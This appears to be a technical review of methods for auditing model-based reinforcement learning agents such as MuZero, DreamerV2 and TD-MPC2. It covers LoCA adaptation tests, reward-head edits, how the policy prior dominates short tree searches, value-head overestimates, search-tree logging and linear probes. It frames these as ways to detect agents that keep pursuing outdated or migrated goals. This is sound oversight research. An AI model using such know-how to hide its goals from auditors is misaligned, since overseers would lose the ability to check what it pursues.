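Psychologists developed this test on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and returns the lever, which no longer delivers food. The experimenter withholds the food because the rat could otherwise learn from each disappointing result, and a drop in pressing would not show that it had foreseen the result.

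According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a survey of predictive learning in brains and machines, a goal-directed animal stops pressing because it no longer wants the outcome, while a habitual animal keeps pressing because nothing has lowered the value of pressing itself. Experimenters have seen both behaviors in rats, which tend to press less after moderate training but often continue after extensive training. In machine learning, the goal-directed animal corresponds to a model-based agent, which plans with a model of the world, and the habitual animal corresponds to a model-free agent, which learns the value of actions directly from past rewards.

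Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, turned this one-off test into one they could repeat on every trial. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials, beginning each trial by picking one of two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. Each second screen offered two more options, each with its own slowly drifting chance of paying money.

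Suppose symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and symbol B does the reverse. A person picks A, lands on the blue screen, and wins money there. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will pick A again. Someone who plans will tend to pick B, because it leads to the blue screen more often. If the win raises the value of the blue screen by 0.1, it raises the planned value of A by 0.03 and that of B by 0.07.

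People used both stored values and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. In the model that best fitted their choices, the median weight was 61% on stored values and 39% on planned ones. A partial response to a changed reward is therefore normal, and we should expect one from an agent like MuZero, which adds predicted rewards to a stored value estimate.

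In simulations reported in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning does not improve performance on this task, so a person who can plan has little reason to do so. This makes the task a weaker test of planning ability. A test for artificial agents should be designed so that ignoring the new reward lowers performance.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed such a test and called it Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two places that end the task, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. All other places pay nothing. Around T1 is a small zone that the agent can enter but cannot leave before the episode ends.

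| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | anywhere |

During Phase 2, the agent experiences only the lower reward at T1. To do well from other starting points, it has to combine this with what it learned earlier about T2 and how to reach it.

The change is local, but it reverses the best choice almost everywhere. With the discount factor of 0.97 that van Seijen and colleagues used in a small grid, a reward twice as large justifies up to 22 extra steps. In Phase 1 the agent should head for T1 unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. From Phase 2 on, the same rule applies with T1 and T2 swapped. Leike and colleagues predicted that agents that plan would adapt quickly to a changed reward model. If that is right, such agents should pass this test easily.

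In the original version, the researchers paused training at intervals during Phase 3 and started the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2. They recorded the fraction of episodes $f_i$ in which it reached T2 within a time limit, and computed

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between two evaluations. An agent that switches to T2 during Phase 2 has a regret of zero. One that never reaches T2 for the first 5,000 steps of Phase 3 and always does so afterwards has a regret of 5,000.

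| Task | Agent | LoCA regret, thousands of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | planner that recomputes all values at every step | 0 |
| Grid | planner that updates only the current state's value | 1.72 |
| Grid | Sarsa(λ), model-free | 14.92 |
| Grid | Q-learning, model-free | 39.52 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best setting | 2.24 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, worst reported setting | 6.12 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa(λ), model-free | 7.30 |

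The first planner still had zero regret when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn ten times more slowly or added an irrelevant feature that multiplied the number of states by five. The score therefore separates good planning from fast learning, at least when an agent can end up with an accurate model.

The MuZero experiment used Mountain Car, a classic task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom with the car almost at rest. The agent was an open-source implementation that ran 50 simulations per decision, and doubling that number made no substantial difference. Random noise in the policy prior at the root of the search mattered more. A moderate amount gave the best result, but with much more, MuZero no longer learned the right behavior.

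MuZero did better than the model-free agent, with a regret of 2.24 against 7.30, but did not adapt fully in Phase 2. Its lower regret doesn't show that the new reward had reached most of its value estimates. As *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) explains, any regret above zero comes from relearning in Phase 3, when the agent can again go everywhere, and many techniques unrelated to planning speed up relearning.

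The improved test therefore gives only a yes or no. It compares the agent's average return in every phase with the best possible return. An agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. If it never learns Phase 1 well, the test is inconclusive.

### Three planners that learn the same task equally well

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple planners in the grid, each using a table that stores a separate value for every square. Each planner learns a model of rewards and movements, and at every step it updates one square's value by applying the Bellman equation to that model. The first planner updates a square picked at random from the whole grid, and the second updates the square where the agent is standing. The third also picks squares at random, but its model predicts two steps ahead.

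All three learned Phase 1 about equally well, but only the first adapted in Phase 2. The other two mostly moved back and forth until time ran out and earned nothing. The model-free agent kept going to T1 and collecting its reward of 1, so it scored higher than those two. An auditor who looked only at returns could conclude that the model-free agent had adapted best, although its behavior had not changed.

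The second planner moves back and forth because squares outside the zone keep their old, higher values. Suppose the square just inside the zone is 4 steps from T1 and the square just outside is 5 steps away, and ignore the random slips that Wan and colleagues built into the grid. Phase 2 lowers the value of the inner square to $0.97^3$, or 0.91. The outer square keeps its old value of $4 \times 0.97^4$, or 3.54, and the one behind it keeps 3.43. From further out, the agent follows the rising values to the edge of the zone. At the edge, going in is worth 0.91 and stepping back is worth 3.43, so the agent steps back. The outer square then has the highest value within reach, so the agent returns to it.

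Wan and colleagues call this failure mode 1, in which the planner relies on values that it updates only for the states it visits. The planner's reward table is correct everywhere, with 1 for T1 and 2 for T2, and a full calculation from the table would send the agent to T2. But the planner hasn't used the new rewards to update the values that determine the agent's choice. These values still rank squares by their closeness to T1, which neither the rewards nor the dynamics justify any longer. An auditor would see the same pattern in goal migration, though here the cause is that the values reflect an outdated reward, not that the agent confuses means with ends.

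Further evidence comes from Dyna, a family of agents that train their values on steps generated by a learned model. An existing version with a linear value function failed to adapt on Mountain Car. When Wan and colleagues changed it to plan from a stored collection of states the agent had visited, it came close to the best return in Phase 2. The collection had to be large, because in a small one, states from the zone soon replaced all the others, and planning updated values only there.

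MuZero has a version of the same fault. Its training targets use the search values it stored when it made each recording. During Phase 2 it makes new recordings only in the zone. When it replays an older recording from elsewhere, it trains on values it computed when T1's reward was still 4, which preserves the old estimates.

Wan and colleagues offer this as part of the reason for MuZero's result, but they ran no experiment on MuZero itself. The regret figures don't show whether MuZero's reward head had learned the new reward. EfficientZero runs new searches on old recordings, which would replace some of the outdated values, but the LoCA studies from 2020 to 2024 did not test it.

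Failure mode 2 explains the third planner. Its model predicts where the agent will be after two steps, given only the first action, so the prediction depends on the second action the agent used to take. The agent learned to head for T1 in Phase 1, so the model still predicts that a first step towards T2 will be followed by a step back towards T1. van Seijen and colleagues had measured this effect in their own grid. The LoCA regret was 1,680 steps with a model that looked 1 step ahead, 24,870 with a 2-step model and 34,770 with a 5-step model. When the agents learned the second task from scratch, the order reversed and the 5-step model did best. A design choice that helps on one fixed task can therefore make an agent much slower to respond to a new reward.

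### When the reward model itself is wrong

Wan and colleagues next tested two agents that take only images as input, PlaNet and DreamerV2. PlaNet searches over action sequences and scores them by predicted reward, without a value head. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, trains an actor and a critic inside its model. The task was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm earns reward for every step its tip spends on a target. The researchers placed two targets in opposite corners and put a one-way boundary around one.

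Both agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past recordings. At the start of Phase 2 it is full of recordings in which T1 gives a reward of 4. Wan and colleagues therefore tested two versions of each agent, one that kept its buffer and one that emptied it at each change of phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither PlaNet nor DreamerV2 adapted in Phase 2 in either version. DreamerV2 with the old buffer stayed at the wrong target even after much longer training in Phase 3.

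The researchers then plotted the reward that DreamerV2's reward head predicted for each position of the arm. With the old buffer, the head still predicted too much reward at T1 at the end of Phase 2. A follow-up study put the prediction at about 2.5. Since the reward at T2 is 2, a perfect planner using this reward head would also go to T1. With the emptied buffer, the prediction at T1 was right, but the predictions for the rest of the space were completely wrong. All the recent data came from the zone, and the network had lost what it had learned about other places, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

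These are failure modes 3 and 4, in which a large buffer mixes old rewards with new ones and a small buffer lets the network forget. Both are confounds for an auditor, because the agent's choices may have followed its reward head closely even though they didn't follow the real reward. PlaNet's result supports this reading, because PlaNet has no value head and so outdated values can't explain its failure. Of the results so far, only those from the simple planners clearly show an agent modeling the reward correctly but failing to update its values to match.

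### Two repairs

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, used a buffer that discards the oldest recording near the new one, whereas an ordinary buffer, once full, discards the oldest recording overall. New recordings of T1 therefore replace old recordings of T1, while the recordings of T2 stay. A small network, trained at the start, measures nearness by placing states that are one action apart close together.

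With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all got close to the best return in Phase 2. DreamerV2's reward head now predicted about 1 at T1 and stayed accurate elsewhere. On Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 recordings, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

This repair did not change how DreamerV2 trains its critic and actor. Once the reward head was correct, continued training was enough for both to adapt to the new reward. The repaired buffer probably also helped avoid failure mode 1, because DreamerV2 starts its simulated rollouts from recorded states, and recordings from the whole space let it update its values everywhere.

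The same study shows that the result can depend on when the agent is tested. In a small grid with image input, Dyna agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in Phase 2 and then got worse. For a while, their buffers held enough new recordings for the agents to correct T1 and enough old ones for them to remember T2, so a single test at that point would have classed them as adaptive.

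Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the reward head instead. Their agent groups states by the reward they give and gives each group its own reward head. In every run it settled on three heads, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. When a classifier flags rewards that don't fit past experience, the agent deletes the outdated recordings for the affected group, freezes the rest of its world model and retrains that group's reward head. It keeps updating its value estimates with predictions from all three heads.

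Agents with divided reward heads adapted faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer. They also adapted when the rewards were noisy and the zone around T1 was slippery. But both repairs have been shown to work only on small tasks. In Reacher, the arm needs about 25 actions to reach a target, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that longer tasks may need better planning as well as a better buffer.

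### Newer agents

No LoCA test of DreamerV3 seems to have been published. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3, but their Dreamer agent uses the settings of the 2023 study, which ran DreamerV2. The closest result is in *Mars* (2024), which tested a DreamerV3 agent trained in the survival game Crafter in worlds with altered rules. Its average reward was 11.5 in the original world, 5.3 with altered terrain, and 1.2 when terrain, survival rules and the order of tasks had all changed. The agent performs badly under new rules, but this result doesn't show which part is at fault, because the changes would cause errors in its dynamics function and actor as well as its critic.

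*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that Dreamer's world model, actor and critic learn from different signals, so they respond differently when the environment changes. Auditors of such an agent have to check each component separately.

### A reward edit as an audit

LoCA changes the reward in the environment and waits for the agent to learn about it, which introduces the confounds. An auditor with access to the network could instead change the reward head's output directly, for example by replacing its prediction of 4 for entering T1 with 1. The audit proposed here builds on the LoCA results and makes this same edit under three conditions, which differ in how much of the agent may change afterwards.

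The auditor can edit the reward head's output while leaving every learned weight unchanged and the search running. Suppose an agent is in a corridor, 12 steps from T1 at the left end and 12 steps from T2 at the right. It can walk either way or wait. The discount factor is 0.97, the planning horizon is 5 steps, and the value head is exactly right for the old rewards. No plan reaches either end, so the edit doesn't change any score. Walking left still scores 2.86 and walking right 2.11, so the agent still goes left.

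The edit starts to affect the agent's choice only when the agent arrives next to T1. Entering now scores 1. Waiting beside T1 for five steps scores $4 \times 0.97^5$, or 3.43, because the value head still outputs 4 for the waiting square. The agent therefore stops there and never enters, much like the simple planner at the edge of the zone.

A longer horizon helps only once it reaches 34 steps, when the agent starts turning right. From the middle of the corridor, reaching T2 scores $2 \times 0.97^{11}$, or 1.43. Walking to the square beside T1 and waiting there until the plan ends scores $4 \times 0.97^H$, which is higher for every horizon $H$ from 12 to 33.

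This agent is working correctly. Its value head learned the old task, and the auditor then changed the task. If choices don't follow the edit in this condition, the result shows how strongly the agent depends on its value head, but not whether the value head contains a migrated goal. Raising a reward within the horizon is a better check than lowering one of whether the search uses the reward head at all. DreamerV3 acts without a search, so no edit of this kind can affect its choices.

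The auditor discards the old value head and computes new values (a refitted value) from the edited reward head and the dynamics function. In the corridor with a horizon of 5, walking right then scores 1.43 and walking left scores 1.05, so the agent turns right. If an agent ignored the edit when its weights were frozen but follows it here, the old value head had kept it heading for T1.

If the agent still heads for T1, something other than the reward is the cause. The policy prior may still steer most simulations to the left, so the auditor should repeat the test with equal probabilities for all actions. The dynamics function may also predict the path to T2 poorly. The auditor also needs a control run that recomputes the values without editing the reward. In that run, a sound agent should choose much as it did before.

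In full retraining, the auditor lets the whole agent learn again under the new reward, with access to the whole environment. Nearly every learning method will eventually switch to T2, as Wan and colleagues note about Phase 3, so a switch is weak evidence of what the original agent was pursuing. Retraining also overwrites the value head that the auditor wanted to examine. A failure to switch is more surprising, but outdated recordings can cause it, as they did when DreamerV2 kept its old buffer.

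| Condition | What may change | If choices follow the edit | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen, search running | reward output only | predicted reward outweighs the old values in these situations | the old values dominate, which is normal for a sound agent |
| Values recomputed | reward output and values | any earlier resistance came from the old value head | suspect the policy prior, the dynamics function or the search |
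| Full retraining | everything | the agent can learn the new task | suspect old recordings or too little exploration |

The method of Alver and colleagues falls between the last two conditions. They changed only the reward head, froze the rest of the world model and let the values adjust to the new reward. But the head learned that reward from experience, and they ran no version with frozen values, so the experiment doesn't show how far the old values alone would have taken the agent towards T1.

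Some precautions follow from the LoCA results. After the edit, the auditor should map the reward head's output over the whole space, as Wan and colleagues did. The map should include the simulated latent states that the search will use, since these can differ from encodings of real screens. The auditor should also record both where the agent goes and what it earns, because the agent that ignored the new reward in the grid earned more than two of the planners did.

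For comparison, a milder edit could lower the reward for T1 from 4 to 3, which is still more than the reward for T2. An agent in the middle of the corridor should then keep going left in every condition. If it turns right, the edit has disturbed something other than the reward for T1.

The amount of training may matter too. Rats that had pressed the lever for a long time were the ones that kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Artificial agents may not behave the same way, but an auditor could check by repeating the edit on copies of the agent saved at different stages of training.

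## Which part of the search drives the choice: experiments that remove one part at a time

If an auditor edits the reward head and the agent's choices stay the same, the value head, the policy prior or the search may be driving those choices. Several groups have removed or replaced one of these parts and measured how the agent's performance changed. They were studying what planning adds to an agent's score rather than what the agent was pursuing, but their results also indicate where in the search a preference can enter.

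### How the search decides which plan to extend

MuZero's planning method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats three stages, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call selection, expansion and backup. Selection starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each latent state $s$ it follows the action $a$ with the highest selection score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the simulated plans that took this action, $P(s,a)$ is its probability under the policy prior, $N(s,a)$ is its visit count, and $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to all actions from that state. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 visits. The second term is an exploration bonus that is large for actions the prior favors and shrinks as the search tries them. Because rewards can have any size, MuZero first rescales the average scores to lie between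 0 and 1, which keeps the two terms comparable.

Expansion then adds one new latent state to the tree, and backup updates the averages and counts along the path.

Suppose that $c$ is 1.25 and the actions from some state have had 24 visits so far. Action A has an average score of 0.60, a prior of 0.05 and 4 visits. Action B has an average score of 0.55, a prior of 0.90 and 20 visits. Their selection scores are

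$$\text{A: } 0.60 + 1.25 \times 0.05 \times \frac{\sqrt{24}}{5} = 0.66 \qquad \text{B: } 0.55 + 1.25 \times 0.90 \times \frac{\sqrt{24}}{21} = 0.81$$

The search tries B next, although A has the higher average score and B has already had five times as many visits.

A third action, C, has the remaining prior of 0.05 and no visits yet. MuZero starts untried actions at an average score of 0, so C's selection score is only 0.31. As long as A's average stays at 0.60, C cannot get its first visit until the total number of visits passes 92. An Atari search stops at 50, so the agent would decide without having searched C.

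### Visit counts as a compromise with the prior

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what this rule does over many simulations. The share of visits that each action receives approximates the distribution $y$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

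The first sum is the score the agent would get on average if it picked actions according to $y$. The second sum, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $y$ equals the policy prior and grows as $y$ moves away from it. Here $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The weight $\lambda_N$ scales the divergence penalty and falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so 16 times as many simulations reduce it to about a quarter.

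The solution has a simple form:

$$y(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. If two actions have the same score, and one has half the prior of the other, it gets half the visits. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, a 2026 follow-up, points out that these shares make the selection scores of all the actions equal. In the example, the common score would be 0.77 after 24 visits.

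The table applies the formula to the three actions. It holds their average scores fixed, with C at 0, and keeps $c$ at 1.25.

| Simulations | Penalty weight | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.23 | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.17 | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 30% | 69% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 78% | 22% | 0.1% |

Action A becomes the most visited only after about 1,800 simulations. After 50 simulations, the number MuZero uses in Atari, an agent that samples its action in proportion to each action's share of the visits would pick B more than nine times in ten, even though the reward and value heads together favor A. A short search mostly follows the prior, so even correct reward and value heads do not determine the choice.

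Training reduces this gap over time. MuZero trains the prior to match the visit counts, so A's prior would rise from 5% to about 7% after one round, and would keep rising if A's score stayed ahead. After training ends, the prior stops updating, so in a new environment it still reflects which actions did well in the training environment.

Grill and colleagues also explain why visit counts can be a poor summary of a short search. If the search finds a very good plan near the end, the average score changes at once, but the counts need many more simulations to reflect it. Some actions never get a visit. They instead compute the shares directly from the scores with the formula above. This version performed consistently across search lengths, while the original did badly with few simulations. An auditor should therefore record the average scores as well as the counts.

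### What remains when MuZero stops planning

MuZero uses its search to produce training targets, to choose actions while it collects training data, and to choose actions after training. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) switches these uses off in different combinations on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small Pacman clone called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). On the paper's scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the full MuZero agent scores 100.

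| Variant | Training targets | Actions during training | Actions after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step of look-ahead | prior | prior | 46.7 |
| Data | one step of look-ahead | search | prior | 66.7 |
| Learn | full search | prior | prior | 68.5 |
| Learn+Data | full search | search | prior | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | full search | search | search | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from planning during training. An agent that had trained with search but then acted from the prior alone still reached a median score of 90.3. It kept at least 87% of its score in six of the eight tasks, but scored only 32.6 in Acrobot and 55.5 in Go. In Go, removing the search lowered the share of games won against a strong amateur-level program from 72% to 40%.

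More search after training did not always help. On the seven tasks other than Go, raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the agents' usual scores by a median of 4.7 percentage points, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast between Atari and Go. In Atari, MuZero played well from the prior alone and stopped improving at around 100 simulations, but in Go it kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those used in training.

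These results weaken the argument that a planner's reward head can be trusted because the agent uses it on every simulated step just before acting. If the agent does nearly as well without using it at that stage, the reward head has had most of its influence earlier, through the training of the prior. An auditor who edits the reward head of a frozen agent may see little change because the prior already determines most choices.

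But agents with similar scores can choose different actions, and Hamrick and colleagues measured reward, not how often the search overruled the prior. Most of their tests also used the environment in which the agent had trained, while an auditor cares more about unfamiliar ones. To test agents in unfamiliar environments, they trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on a different kind of maze. Searching with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the new kind of maze.

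Deep look-ahead mattered little for training the prior. In most tasks, trees two steps deep worked about as well as trees of unlimited depth, and they gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. With steady rewards and the discount factor of 0.995 used for Atari, about 1% of a two-step plan's score would come from the reward head and 99% from the value head. A prior trained this way would therefore depend almost entirely on the value head's estimates.

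### Correct rewards, a correct model and bad choices

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and picked the action with the highest score. Any amount of this search made the trained agents perform far worse.

The result was the same when the search used the real simulator, so that the value head was the only learned part it relied on. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once and pick the one that looks best. An agent that did this played much worse than one that just followed its prior. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value head makes large errors after actions that the prior rarely picks, because the agent has little experience of what follows them.

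Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the derived case of an agent with perfect rewards, perfect dynamics and a faulty value head. Here, the hidden bonus in that derivation was large enough to ruin the agent's play. The breadth-first version made the problem worse by keeping the highest value it found instead of an average, because taking the highest value favors whichever state the value head overrates most.

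The experiment does not show goal migration. The value errors may have been random, or they may have favored a particular feature, such as boxes near a target, even when the agent could no longer push them onto it. An auditor could find out which by running the same breadth-first search and checking whether the overrated states have something in common.

### Predicted rewards for plans the agent rarely tries

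Hamrick and colleagues tested the value head with correct rewards and a correct model. Jinke He and colleagues instead tested the learned model and its reward predictions without the value head. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

They first took situations from each agent's own play and listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other two tasks. For each sequence, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment gave. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error. This pattern appeared in all three tasks and seemed to grow stronger with further training, perhaps because the agents' behavior became less varied.

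Errors also grew with the length of the plan, even for the agent's usual behavior. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training badly mispredicted the rewards of the better policies the same agents learned later. A low predicted reward for a plan may therefore mean only that the agent has not yet learned to carry it out.

He and colleagues then let the agents plan with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. In Cart Pole, planning worked to some extent, though much less well than the same search with the real environment as its model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

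The failure does not show how a complete MuZero agent would behave with a uniform prior. To isolate the model, He and colleagues replaced the value head with random rollouts, which continue a plan with random actions and add up the predicted rewards. In Lunar Lander, these rollouts could extend a plan to 128 steps, although training ran the model for only 10 steps at a time. Some of the failure may come from these long, random plans.

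There is better evidence that the prior protects the search from the model's errors. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues compared the plans the search simulated with and without the prior. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions and its reward predictions were more accurate. Removing the prior also harmed search with the learned model more than search with the real environment, except in Breakout. They caution that their findings may not apply to agents trained with extra losses on the model, such as EfficientZero. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on a MuZero-style agent from 2025 or 2026.

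Auditors are most interested in the rewards predicted for unusual plans, such as disabling a sensor or taking a route the agent never took in training, but these predictions are also the least reliable. A low reward from the reward head may reflect what the agent learned about the plan, or it may be an arbitrary output for a latent state unlike any in training.

The agent may also never consider the plan. Suppose one action at the root keeps an average score of 0.6. In a search of 50 simulations, an untried action then needs a prior of at least 7% to get a single visit, and in a search of 800 it needs about 1.6%. Deeper in the tree, where a state may have had only ten visits, an untried action needs 15%. MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root to encourage exploration, but not further down. The search is therefore particularly likely to miss a plan whose second or third step is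 unusual.

A faulty reward prediction can therefore stay harmless as long as the prior keeps the search away from the plans it affects. It may start to matter when someone gives the agent more simulations or trains it further. The test with equal action probabilities, suggested earlier for reward edits, removes the prior's influence but also sends the search into plans that the model predicts badly. An auditor could instead raise the prior of one action at a time and run the resulting plans in the real environment to check the predictions.

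### When the planner and the prior drift apart

TD-MPC2, the planner for continuous movement, has another source of value errors. Its value head learns to estimate the return of the policy prior, but the planner collects the training data. Planned actions are usually better than the prior's, so the data contain few of the situations the prior would get into.

In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the prior act alone for 100 episodes and compared its average return with the value head's estimate.

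| Task | Dimensions of the action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

They explain with a small example why training does not remove these errors. An agent that looks one step ahead can reach a good ending or a worse one that its value head overrates. When it starts on the left, the planner always finds the good ending, so the agent never visits the other or learns that its estimate is too high. When it starts on the right, the same estimate leads it to the worse ending. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have reached the overrated ending early in training and corrected the error.

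Good planning within the horizon can thus leave a mistake beyond it uncorrected. A migrated goal would persist just as easily as a random error if the planner kept the agent away from situations that would expose it.

Lin and colleagues also use a bound on the cost of such errors. If the model and the search are perfect and the value head is never wrong by more than $\xi$, an agent that plans $H$ steps ahead falls short of the best possible return by at most

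$$\frac{2\gamma^{H}\xi}{1-\gamma^{H}}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this worst case is 198 times $\xi$ for an agent that looks one step ahead and 65 times $\xi$, about a third as much, for one that looks three steps ahead. The total can be much larger than a single error because the agent may be misled again at every decision.

The percentages in the table don't show how much the errors changed the agent's choices, since equal errors at every end state cancel out. They also compare the estimate with what the prior earns, and the full agent may earn more because it plans. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) finds that much of TD-MPC2's performance on difficult movement tasks comes from planning at decision time, unlike MuZero's performance in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. It concludes that the value head, which describes a weaker policy, gives the planner inaccurate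 estimates of what will follow a plan.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the errors affected behavior. Lin and colleagues added a term to the prior's training that pulls it towards the actions the planner took. The overestimates became much smaller in all four tasks, and the average return across 13 humanoid tasks more than doubled. The corrected agents also moved more cautiously than the original agents, which made exaggerated movements. Since the new term changes the prior as well as the value head, better values may not account for all of the improvement.

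*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) leaves the value head unchanged and makes the planner more cautious. The planner uses several value heads and subtracts a penalty from a plan's score when their estimates disagree. This should help with random errors in unfamiliar situations. It would probably not catch a migrated goal, because value heads trained on the same recordings could all have learned to overrate keys, and their estimates would then agree.

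### What a search log can show

MuZero's search tree already stores the visit count, average score, prior, predicted reward and next latent state for every action in it. An auditor who saves the tree after each decision can see which options the agent considered, how far ahead it followed them, and which it never tried.

The log can also separate the influence of the reward head from that of the value head, if it includes the value computed for each new state. The method is a derived proposal. It follows from the way backup works, but no published study seems to have applied it to a trained agent. Every simulation sends up a sum of predicted rewards plus one discounted value, so an action's average score splits exactly into two averages:

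$$Q(a) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{H_i}\gamma^{\,k-1}\hat r_{i,k}}_{\text{from the reward head}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{H_i}\,\hat v_i}_{\text{from the value head}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of simulations that took action $a$, $H_i$ is the length of simulation $i$, and $\hat v_i$ is the value at its end. Suppose the scores of actions A and B from the earlier example split as follows.

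| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| From the reward head | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| From the value head | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Policy prior | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Visits | 4 | 20 |

A's total score is 0.05 higher than B's because the value head favors A by 0.30, while the reward head favors B by 0.25. The agent would still usually choose B because of the prior. An auditor who saw only the choice might conclude that the agent was following its predicted rewards, and would miss that its value head favored A. The split between the heads should use the scores before MuZero rescales them. Rescaling multiplies all differences between actions by the same factor, but it also subtracts a constant that belongs to neither head.

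Logging is simpler for TD-MPC2 because each candidate plan is a single path with one value at its end. With 512 plans of 3 steps over 6 rounds, the log would contain 9,216 simulated steps per decision. The log for Spieler and Behnke's planner would need only 15, but it must also include the penalty for disagreement.

A large contribution from the value head is not necessarily a fault, as in the maze with the key and the chest, and the log does not show whether it was justified.

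The split also describes only the tree that the search built. The value head influenced which paths the search extended, and so which predicted rewards appear in the other column. To find out what the agent would have chosen without the value head's influence, the auditor has to change the value head and rerun the search. The log also doesn't cover search-like computation inside the network.

The score of 0 for an untried action is only a starting value and doesn't mean the action is bad. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root and can simulate past the end of a game, so a saved tree may contain plans that could never happen. Training normally teaches the network to give illegal moves a low probability and to keep its value constant after the game ends, but neither is guaranteed in a new situation.

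Researchers have worked on explaining search to users since at least 2020, judging by the earlier studies cited in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025). *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proposes a system that saves the search tree and lets a user ask questions about it. A language model finds the relevant branch and checks whether it contains enough evidence to answer. If it doesn't, the system extends the search from that point before the model writes its answer.

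Extending the tree would help an auditor who asks why the agent ignored an option. The added branches show how the agent would have scored the option if it had searched it, but they did not exist when the agent made its choice, so an auditor should keep them separate from the original log. If an option scores well only in the extended tree, that suggests the agent passed it over because of the prior.

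## Probing and altering the network's internal representations

A search log contains the value head's output for every simulated state, but not which features of the state produced it. An output of 0.94 may reflect a chest that the agent can soon open, or a key that no longer has any use. To find out which, an auditor has to examine the latent state, whose numbers have no labels.

### How a linear probe works

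A linear probe estimates one feature by multiplying each number in the latent state by a weight and adding up the results. To build a probe for "key in hand", the auditor records the agent's latent state in situations with and without a key. The auditor then fits the probe's weights, leaving the agent's network unchanged, so that the sum is close to 1 when the agent has a key and close to 0 when it doesn't. The probe's accuracy on new situations shows how well a simple formula can extract the feature.

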